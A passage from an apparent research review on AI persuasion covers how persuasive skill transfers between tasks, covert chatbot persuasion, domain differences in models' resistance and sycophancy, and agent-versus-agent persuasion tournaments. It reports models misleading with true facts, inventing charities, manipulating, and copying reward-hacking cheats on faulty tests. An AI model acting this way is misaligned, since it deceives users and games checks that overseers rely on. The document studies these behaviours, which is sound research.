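The debater study tested the explanation by making the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. Without these limits, the AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With them, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its lead over the strongest human group, debaters who had returned for about eight hours of coaching. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written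 at any point in their old conversations. Coaching improved their results by a statistically insignificant 1.0 points.

Speed and length changed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Listeners also felt less understood by the slower AI, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results either. The slowed AI made 12 claims per conversation but only tied with the coached debaters, who made about 4.6, judging from their reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won. Debaters may choose better claims or argue each one more persuasively, and the AI may make up for this by making more of them.

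The information explanation still gives a good reason to expect the skill to carry over to new topics. A language model knows something about almost every subject, so it can use the same method on a new one without more training. The method would work less well on topics where the model knows little, or where few facts support the side it has to argue.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, GPT-4o was less persuasive when it had few accurate facts to support its side. When it was told to use only accurate information, its effect in promoting the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect in arguing against them stayed at about 11. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the restriction, partly by using true facts in misleading ways.

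In the 707-issue experiments, telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Ordinary policy questions usually offer enough true claims for either side, so a persuader gains little from inventing more. But a model can become less accurate without being told to fabricate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

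### From opinions to actions

Persuading someone to agree with a petition is a different task from persuading them to sign it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both. The petitions were real, and to sign one, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

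Models can persuade people to act, but the versions that were best at changing opinions were not the best at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for opinions and the worst for signatures.

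The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.55. With eight points, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8. Noise in the measured effects also pushes the correlations towards zero, so a moderate link between the two skills could easily go undetected.

Other results from the same experiments make it more likely that the tasks really differ. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signatures came mostly from people who already did. Conditions in which people reported learning more also had larger effects on opinions (a correlation of 0.87), but not on signing (−0.15). This may be because people who already agree with a petition need a reason to sign it now rather than more facts about the issue.

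No single strategy was best for both tasks. The information strategy was the best for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies freely was the most effective, raising signing by 23.7 points. A persuader that used the information strategy for petitions because it worked best on opinions would therefore have achieved about two thirds of the best available effect, which is quite a lot of transfer.

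The donation experiment in the debater study also suggests that skill at persuasion carries over to new tasks. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. The model needed no new training, but the researchers gave it different instructions from the ones used for political opinions, telling it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. They took that approach from earlier work on persuading people to act, so the model did not have to work out for itself that the new task needed a new method.

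People's actions seem harder to influence when they involve money or when other people can see them. In the DeepMind finance experiments, the odds ratio was 3.44 for changing sides but 1.52 for investing real bonus money in the chosen strategy. The effects on donating to a policy group and on paying for a supplement were not statistically significant. Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. When arguing for the theory, three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. Arguing against the theory cut that share by an average of 24 points across the four models. People may be embarrassed to publicly repeat a theory that they only half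 believe.

### How often a model manipulates

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, report what looks like a striking failure to transfer. They put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, with other models or scripted characters as the targets. For five of the settings they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in two settings and $n$ is the number of models, the correlation is

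$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. The average over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. With only six models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the individual pairs provide little evidence. But if some models were consistently more manipulative than others, the average should have been well above zero.

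The rankings measure what models tend to do rather than how skilled they are at influencing others. In the sales setting, a model's score was the share of its answers to a buyer that were false or misleading, so a model that could easily deceive buyers but declined to would rank last. In bargaining, the score was how often the model overstated its valuation by more than 10%. In a hiring-style committee, it came from a private rating that the model gave before any discussion began, and in a game about a shared fund, it was how little the model contributed.

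Only the debate setting measured influence, by recording whether three model jurors moved towards a false claim. Even in that setting, the jurors' starting opinions affected the outcome much more than the models' instructions or incentives did. The most successful model in debate was the least manipulative in sales, but this is hardly surprising, since debate measured success at persuading and sales measured willingness to mislead.

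Other studies confirm that how often a model uses manipulation is a poor guide to whether it works. In the DeepMind policy experiments, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not significantly increase belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, belief in them fell by 14 points, but this doesn't show that the model is a weak persuader, because it argued against the theory in most conversations.

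The ICML result is decent evidence that a model's willingness to manipulate depends on the task, but very weak evidence about whether its skill does. A developer can't learn from a bargaining game how often a model will mislead customers, but the model's ability to mislead might still carry over from the game to customers.

### From experiments to everyday use

All the human experiments so far paid people to have a persuasive conversation or to read persuasive text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot mainly for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with features like those of commercial products and recruited registered voters from three American states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three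 groups.

For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each member of one of these two groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

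Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The most obvious reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely got to make its case. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. The experiment increased the share of people who met at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. Assuming that the secret instructions had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people reached is

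$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

So rarity accounts for about a factor of two of the difference. Even among the people it reached, secret persuasion was about a fifth as effective as the open conversation.

Much of that remaining factor probably comes from how short the arguments were. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a secret conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If models persuade by supplying a lot of information, they have little chance to do so in a passing remark. More frequent remarks didn't seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions did not move further.

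Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the secret arguments were days or weeks old by then. Among users who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure, although those users may differ from the rest in ways that affect the comparison. Persuasion also faded in the paid experiments. In the 707-issue experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving.

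The tenfold gap doesn't measure how much persuasive skill a model loses outside an experiment, because secrecy, brevity and delay all changed along with the setting. Both models behind the chatbot could argue the topic. In a separate paid test, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

An earlier test on the same platform helps separate these explanations. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The topic was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a chatbot on a familiar platform can be fairly persuasive once people are discussing the subject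 with it.

A company could try to close the gap by having its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue at greater length, but users would then be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using or recommend it. However, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train it to persuade or give it slanted sources.

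For most political topics, I therefore expect the effect of a chatbot in daily use to be much closer to the field result than to the paid experiments. The effect may not shrink in the same way when a fundraiser, salesperson or scammer uses an AI to write messages. The purpose of those conversations is to make a request, so the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up, although it still has to get people to reply.

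## How a model's resistance to persuasion varies by subject

Language models resist persuasion much better on some subjects than on others. A model may give in more on a subject because it is less skilled at resisting persuasion there, because it knows less about the subject, or because the persuader had better arguments. Only the first explanation would support the claim that resistance needs to be trained separately in each domain.

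### Six models in three domains

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on yes/no questions about general facts, biomedical research and social bias. The social bias questions asked whether a post was hateful. To avoid ambiguous questions, the researchers kept only the 1,236 that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence.

Each model first answered the question without any pressure, then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. GPT-4o had written these messages and was allowed to make up facts. Each conversation used one kind of appeal: repetition, logic, the credibility of a source, or emotion. After every message, the researchers asked the question again in a prompt that was not added to the conversation, and read the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method can detect when a model argues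 against a false claim but would now answer the question differently.

Other versions added one of six strategies. The researchers presented the persuader as a member of the model's own group or as its supervisor, rewrote the messages to sound more polite or to include statistics, or told the model that it had low self-esteem or low confirmation bias.

The table shows robustness without these added strategies. Robustness is the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from the right answer to the wrong one during the four messages.

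| Model | General facts | Medicine | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Average | 43.5 | 18.0 | 37.7 |

Medicine was the weakest domain for every model except Llama 3.3-70B, which did worst on social bias. Four models did better on social bias than on general facts, while Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B did much worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the high social bias scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B.

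However, the models that resisted persuasion in one domain also tended to resist it in the others. The rank correlation between the six models' robustness scores is 0.94 for general facts and medicine, 0.83 for medicine and social bias, and 0.71 for general facts and social bias. With so few models, only the 0.94 is statistically significant. Still, some of these models seem to give up their answers more readily than others in general, though resistance also varies by subject.

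The differences between subjects also depend on how the researchers set up the test. When they had Qwen 2.5-7B give a confidence score with each answer, its robustness on social bias fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, making its strongest subject its weakest. On general facts it fell only from 57.9% to 52.9%. Presenting the persuader as a supervisor made Mistral 7B more robust, raising its social bias score from 45.5% to 75.4%.

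### Training resistance on all three domains at once

Huang and colleagues then tried to train the models to resist persuasion. For each model, they collected 500 cases in which it had started with the right answer but given in. They fine-tuned the model on 400 of these cases to identify the persuader's tactic and keep its answer, and tested it on the other 100. A model could resist in some of these cases even before training, because in each case it had given in only under some conditions.

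| Model | General facts | Medicine | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.0 → 98.5 | 40.4 → 95.7 | 83.9 → 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 71.5 → 58.3 | 28.2 → 59.0 | 21.0 → 87.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 34.1 → 34.7 | 21.9 → 23.1 | 50.0 → 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 35.1 → 35.1 | 3.7 → 6.7 | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6 → 61.8 | 33.6 → 79.0 | 54.5 → 99.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5 → 11.3 | 4.3 → 4.6 | 5.7 → 17.6 |

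These figures again leave out the added strategies. Averaged over all the persuasion conditions, GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6% and Mistral 7B 79.3%, while both Llama models stayed below 14%. The size of Mistral's gain is uncertain because Huang and colleagues give an overall starting figure of 35.7%, but their domain figures imply about 49%. The training methods also differed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but trained the other models by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

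The gains were uneven even though the training data covered all three domains. Mistral 7B improved by about 45 points on medicine and social bias but only 3 on general facts, and Qwen 2.5-72B became less robust on general facts.

The experiment can't show whether resistance transfers to other domains, because the training and test cases came from the same three. Training on medicine and general facts alone, then testing on social bias, would have been much more informative. The test also contained no valid corrections, so it couldn't detect whether a model was simply rejecting every correction. Training a model only to resist can make it less likely to accept valid corrections, according to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026).

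An instruction that named no subject made both models more robust in all three domains, which is some evidence that their susceptibility to persuasion was partly general. When the researchers told the models to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments, GPT-4o-mini's overall robustness rose from 60.1% to 95.0% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 13.1% to 39.2%. The instruction may also have made them reject good arguments.

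### Knowing the answer and being able to check it

The weak medical results could mean that the models knew less medicine. A correct answer can be close to a guess, and a guess is easier to change. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both how far a claim moves the model and how firmly it held its original answer.

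Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the right answer on a yes/no question, and suppose a persuasive message lowers the log-odds of that answer by $s$. The model changes its answer if

$$s > \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $s = 2$, a model that starts at 95% drops to 72% and keeps its answer, while a model that starts at 70% drops to 24% and changes it. The message had the same force in both cases, but only the second counts as giving in. Since Huang and colleagues selected questions by GPT-4o's confidence, a model as small as Llama 3.2-3B may have been close to guessing on some of them.

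Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested the knowledge explanation more directly in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, a paper on models' tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The researchers gave eight models logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer three times. Each model faced every puzzle in 13 conversations, each with a different kind of pressure. For each conversation, the researchers used the model's first answers in the other 12 to judge whether it could solve the puzzle unaided. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they almost never could.

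Models also adopted the user's wrong answer more often when it was harder to refute. They did so in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue ruled it out, but in 48.0% when they had to combine 12 or 16 clues. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna the maximum amount of reasoning, they solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer. This is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation, because the models and the subject stayed the same and only the ability to work out the answer changed.

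A model may abandon a correct answer when it finds the user's claim hard to check. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measured how often a user's flat assertion changed answers to questions that the model had a high probability of getting right. The rate was 78.1% for computer science theory and 65.5% for subjects that need calculation, but 44% for the humanities and 34% for biology. The paper's explanation is that a model can check a claim against a fact it remembers but has to redo a calculation, and may go wrong under pressure.

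But some evidence doesn't fit the knowledge explanation. Qwen 2.5-72B presumably knows more medicine than Qwen 2.5-7B, yet it was less robust on the medical questions. It may also have had more correct answers to lose. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only questions that models first answered correctly. On one of its datasets, a Qwen model gave up correct answers more often in languages where it was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across six languages. This result is for only one of several combinations of models and datasets.

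Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that models are harder to sway when they are certain, but can still be swayed. They asked models for verdicts on 240 short moral scenarios, 21 times each, then replayed the conversations with and without a user's opposing opinion. On scenarios where all 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's original verdicts had agreed, the opposing opinion made it change its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often. On the few where its verdicts had been almost evenly split, the increase was 91.7 points. Most scenarios had unanimous verdicts, so these accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions swayed most.

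Knowledge probably explains much of the difference between subjects that have checkable answers, but not all of it. To separate knowledge from resistance, researchers would need to test each model on questions from medicine and another subject, matched so that the model is equally certain of its answers, the false claims are equally hard to check, and the arguments for them are equally strong. If the model still gave in more often on medicine, the remaining difference would be in resistance. The facts-only copy in the ideal experiment would test the same thing. If it improved as much as the copy that practised resisting, the original model's problem was probably a lack of knowledge.

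### Does sycophancy on one subject predict it on another?

Huang and Zhang also tested six of their models on arithmetic, asking whether a number would pass a threshold after several rounds of calculation. A model's sycophancy on the moral scenarios did not reliably predict its sycophancy on arithmetic. On the moral scenarios, a user's opinion moved GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 most. Among questions on which each model was unsure, the effect was more than 60 points smaller on arithmetic than on the moral scenarios for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 still moved by 45.8 points on arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by a moderate 13.1 points on the moral scenarios but by 68 to 75 points on arithmetic.

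This conflicts with the strong correlations in Huang, Kwak and An's data. They tested six models, ranging from a weak 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o-mini, so differences in general ability may have produced similar rankings in every domain. Huang and Zhang compared commercial models from three leading developers, and those models are probably closer in ability. General facts and biomedical research are also more alike than moral judgment and arithmetic.

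A model's training seems to matter more when no answer can be checked. Yang and colleagues ran conversations in which a user pushed a position on a contested policy. Grok 4.3 endorsed the position in 0.4% of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. Grok 4.3 was also the least likely to endorse a user's personal choices, though it did so 38.6% of the time. A model's sycophancy on one kind of open question may therefore help predict its sycophancy on another, even if it does little to predict its sycophancy on arithmetic.

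A subject such as medicine may be too broad a category for measuring resistance to persuasion. In the mental health part of the same test, models almost never gave up simple clinical facts, but they endorsed the user's personal choices in 77% of conversations. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that AI tutors' overall sycophancy rates ranged from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry, and that a few families of misconceptions accounted for most of the sycophancy within each subject. A model could therefore need training on particular chemistry misconceptions without being generally weak in chemistry.

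Changing the form of pressure can change how models rank as much as changing the subject can. In the moral scenarios, how much a model gave in when a user stated the opposite opinion had almost no relation to how much it gave in when a user merely disputed the answer (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated an opinion and by 4.7 when the user mildly questioned its verdict. Yang and colleagues found that the wording of the pressure hardly mattered, but the user pushed a specific answer in all 13 of their versions, so they did not test this contrast.

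*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of sycophancy in a model's internal activity, still worked on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but with its original threshold it did no better than chance on different forms of influence. In the same paper, pruning, which removes selected parts of the network, cut sycophancy from 50.6% to 27.9% on new questions from the datasets used for pruning, and from 53.8% to 29.0% on a separate dataset. Almost all of the gain carried over, but both sets included school-level science questions, so the change of domain was small.

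### Models as judges of legal arguments

In law, a good judge should sometimes change position after hearing an argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Judge models in 20 configurations decided each case after reading one argument from each side.

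Each advocate model appeared at random on either side, so its identity should not have affected a judge that ignored the arguments. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests against each other, the judge's persuadability is

$$\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

The measure is 0 if two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. Its average over all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time.

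Legal content seems to have had a small effect. When two copies of the same model argued against each other, the copy that saw a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Irrelevant features also affected the decisions. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the decision in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. The Qwen judges tended to favour the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

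GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability, probably because it couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was stronger. It did not hold to its own view in a separate test, where Suttle and Lillis first asked the judges to decide without any arguments, then showed them a single argument for the opposite side. GPT-5 nano switched in 82% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 7% to 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% when it saw only the argument, but in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. The law and the argument were the same, so the difference looks like deference to a user who disagrees.

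The results by country seem to contradict the knowledge explanation. Models probably know American law better than Irish law, yet in 34 of 40 comparisons they were more persuadable on the American cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuadability score was about 0.20 on the American cases and 0.07 on the Irish ones. However, a judge that knows the law can better tell a strong argument from a weak one, which raises its persuadability on this measure. There were also only five cases per country, and the differences were statistically significant in just 13 of the 40 comparisons. Since these cases had no agreed right answer, the study can't show whether knowledge helps a model keep a correct answer.

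### Carrying a copied cheat to the next problem

Influence on one task can also affect what a model does on the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

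Vaid then gave agents a second problem with no teammates' work to copy, and the influence carried over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

But it mostly depended on the agent still seeing the earlier conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where no work was labeled "accepted", cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show that an agent that copies a cheat in programming would also break rules in another subject, such as accounting.

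The agents may have copied a method as well as a norm, since the cheat they saw included code that passed. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, reporting the faulty test each time.

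## Persuading and resisting measured in the same models

Several research groups have tested whether persuading and resisting persuasion are a single ability by putting the same models in both roles. They found that the two skills are loosely related at most, and that models differ much more in how well they resist than in how well they persuade. If the two were a single ability, training a model to persuade would also make it harder to persuade, and its skill at persuading could not improve faster than its resistance.

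### A tournament over $100

Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, had eight models from seven companies play a game over $100. The persuader posed as a friendly salesperson or fundraiser. The target had just won the money in a lottery and could pay for anything it found worthwhile, but was told to be careful and to prioritize keeping its winnings. The two exchanged up to ten messages each, while another model tracked how much the target handed over. Every model played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games. The persuaders were told not to deceive, but some invented charities and people in distress anyway.

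The table shows the average share of the $100 that each model took as persuader and lost as target, along with its Elo rating in each role.

| Model | Share taken | Share lost | Persuasion rating | Resistance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28% | 18% | 1428 | 1609 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 19% | 1405 | 1620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 14% | 1415 | 1644 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 4% | 1392 | 1694 |
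| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19% | 13% | 1390 | 1646 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 22% | 1393 | 1600 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 11% | 37% | 1357 | 1502 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 11% | 34% | 1354 | 1550 |

The rank correlation between the two ratings is 0.33 (p = 0.42), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.85. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuading and resisting vary largely independently, but eight models are too few to establish that, because the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a close one.

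The estimate also depends heavily on the method. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the same ratings is 0.63, mainly because Mixtral and Qwen3 Next are weak in both roles. Without those two models, the correlation falls to about −0.4. Ranking the models by the shares of money they took and kept, instead of by Elo, gives a rank correlation of about 0.5. The persuasion ratings in fourth, fifth and sixth place are only three points apart, so a few lucky games could change their order.

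### What a gap in Elo ratings means

All eight models have a higher rating for resistance than for persuasion, by 216 points on average. Sakhawat and Sadab call this a systematic defensive advantage. However, the gap is only another way of expressing how much money changed hands, so it doesn't show that defence is easier or that the worry about persuasion outpacing resistance is misplaced.

In this tournament, the score $S$ in the Elo rule is not a win or a loss but the share of the $100 that the persuader got, and the persuader's rating changes by $24(S - E_P)$ after each game. The slides for a workshop talk on the tournament, *AREG* by Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026), give the target's score as $1 - S$, so the target's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. All ratings start at 1,500. The two roles then drift apart until the expected score $E_P$ matches the average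 share that persuaders actually take. For a gap of 216 points,

$$E_P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{216/400}} \approx 0.22$$

Persuaders actually took about 20% of the money, which would correspond to a rating gap of about 240 points. The ratings had probably not quite settled after 35 games per model in each role.

Resistance ratings therefore come out higher than persuasion ratings whenever targets give away less than half of their money on average. Half is an arbitrary threshold in this game, because the target is instructed to keep its money and the persuader has nothing real to offer. A fundraiser who got 20% of the cash in every stranger's wallet would be very persuasive, but this scoring would still rate the strangers' resistance higher.

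A different scoring rule would reverse the result. Persuaders got some money in about 71% of the games, so if getting any money counted as a win, their ratings would end up about 155 points above the targets' ratings, from the same conversations. The 216-point gap therefore can't show whether defence is easier in general. It also has no bearing on whether either skill transfers.

### Most of the variation lies with the target

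Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, asked a better question, which is how much of the outcome depends on each side. They ran 1,049 games among fifteen agents, with rules close to those of the first tournament. Because every persuader met every target, they could separate the two sides statistically. If persuader $i$ meets target $j$, the share of the money that the target gives away is

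$$y = \mu + p_i + t_j + m_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all games, $p_i$ is how much more than average this persuader takes, and $t_j$ is how much more than average this target gives. $m_{ij}$ covers anything specific to the pairing, and $\varepsilon$ is the luck of a single game. Differences between targets accounted for 47% of the variance in $y$, differences between persuaders for 2%, pairings for 3%, and luck for almost all of the rest.

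Some of the contrast comes from a few extreme agents. Three targets almost never gave anything away, and the researchers had fine-tuned two other agents to persuade, which made them unusually easy targets. Without those five as targets and those two as persuaders, differences among targets accounted for 22% of the variance and differences among persuaders for 4%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the spread among the remaining targets, in percentage points of money given away, was about 2.3 times the spread among the remaining persuaders.

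The persuaders' 2% share of the variance measures how much they differed from one another, so it can be small even when persuasion is effective. If each of the fifteen persuaders had taken $60 from an average target, their share would have been zero.

Small differences between persuaders would be expected if persuasion relies on general skills that every developer's ordinary training improves. The large differences between targets would then come from choices that vary between developers, such as how readily a model should go along with a request. On that reading, the variance split is compatible with influence being the more general skill. It conflicts with the fear that a better persuader will usually prevail, since the choice of target mattered much more than the choice of persuader.

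However, the game may be a poor test of persuasive skill. Gemma 3 4B, a very small Google model, took 21.5% of the money on average, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 21.0%. In experiments with people, larger and newer models are clearly more persuasive. A persuader in this game can't offer checkable evidence or make binding promises, so a skilled persuader has few ways to show its skill.

Sadab and colleagues also varied the appeal, with persuaders raising money for one identifiable person in half of the games and for a group of people in a crisis in the other half. A named individual appeared in 80% of turns in the first version and 44% in the second, but targets gave 19.8% and 22.0% of their money, a difference too small to matter. This rules out one way of improving an appeal, but a persuader trained to find whatever works could try many others.

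Other studies have found the same pattern with beliefs and decisions instead of money. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) reported in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* that models varied far more in susceptibility than in ability to persuade. They had eight models try to change each other's decisions in 100 moral dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas, while the largest models mostly kept theirs. Susceptibility also depended on how ambiguous the dilemma was. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the probability that Haiku gave to an action shifted by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas, but only 0.06 in dilemmas with a clear answer.

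*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimates how much newer models influence one another. In one of its settings, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and another copy of Sonnet each had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they tried to persuade it. Gemma 4 31B was easier to persuade, but not reliably. Gemini 3.1's estimated effect on it was +0.67 in one setting, +0.48 in another and −0.30 in a third. Grok 4.20 had no effect on Gemma in the setting where Gemini 3.1's effect was +0.67. When a target sometimes gives in, the result therefore depends on both the persuader and the setting, and success in one setting may not carry over to another.

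### Good persuaders are not reliably good targets

The larger tournament gives a second estimate of how the two skills are related. Across the fifteen agents, the rank correlation between winning as persuader and winning as target was 0.17 (p = 0.54), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.6. That rules out a very close relationship but not a moderate one. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the better persuaders, taking 25% on average, but it gave away 30% as a target, while Grok 4 did well in both roles.

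In both studies, a model's persuasiveness was a poor predictor of its resistance to persuasion. The studies aren't fully independent, since they use nearly the same game, share an author and include some of the same models.

Even a model's resistance in one version of the game is a poor guide to its resistance in another. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 18% of its money in the first tournament and 2% in the second, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost 13% and then nothing. The second tournament had different opponents, targets had instructions to keep as much money as possible, and every model had to reason in private before replying. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, but none involved training, so a resistance rating describes a model together with its instructions.

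The two studies seem to disagree about how successful targets resist. Sakhawat and Sadab found that targets that asked for proof or credentials tended to lose less (a correlation of 0.38 with successful resistance), while those that refused explicitly, for example by saying "no", tended to lose slightly more (−0.14). Sadab and colleagues found that refusing the first request was the best sign of a strong target. Across their fifteen agents, the rate of first-turn refusal had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the share eventually lost.

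The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a refusal. Sadab and colleagues count any first reply that gives no money, including one that asks for credentials. Explicit refusals may also be correlated with losses because a target under heavy pressure has more occasions to refuse.

The size of a target's first gift strongly predicted whether it would go on to give everything. Targets that first gave $5 or less eventually gave everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% for those that first gave between $25 and $50. In 47% of games the target gave nothing. This pattern looks more like a habit that a target either has or lacks than a careful judgement about each appeal, and a habit of this kind should be easy to train.

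### Training one role at a time

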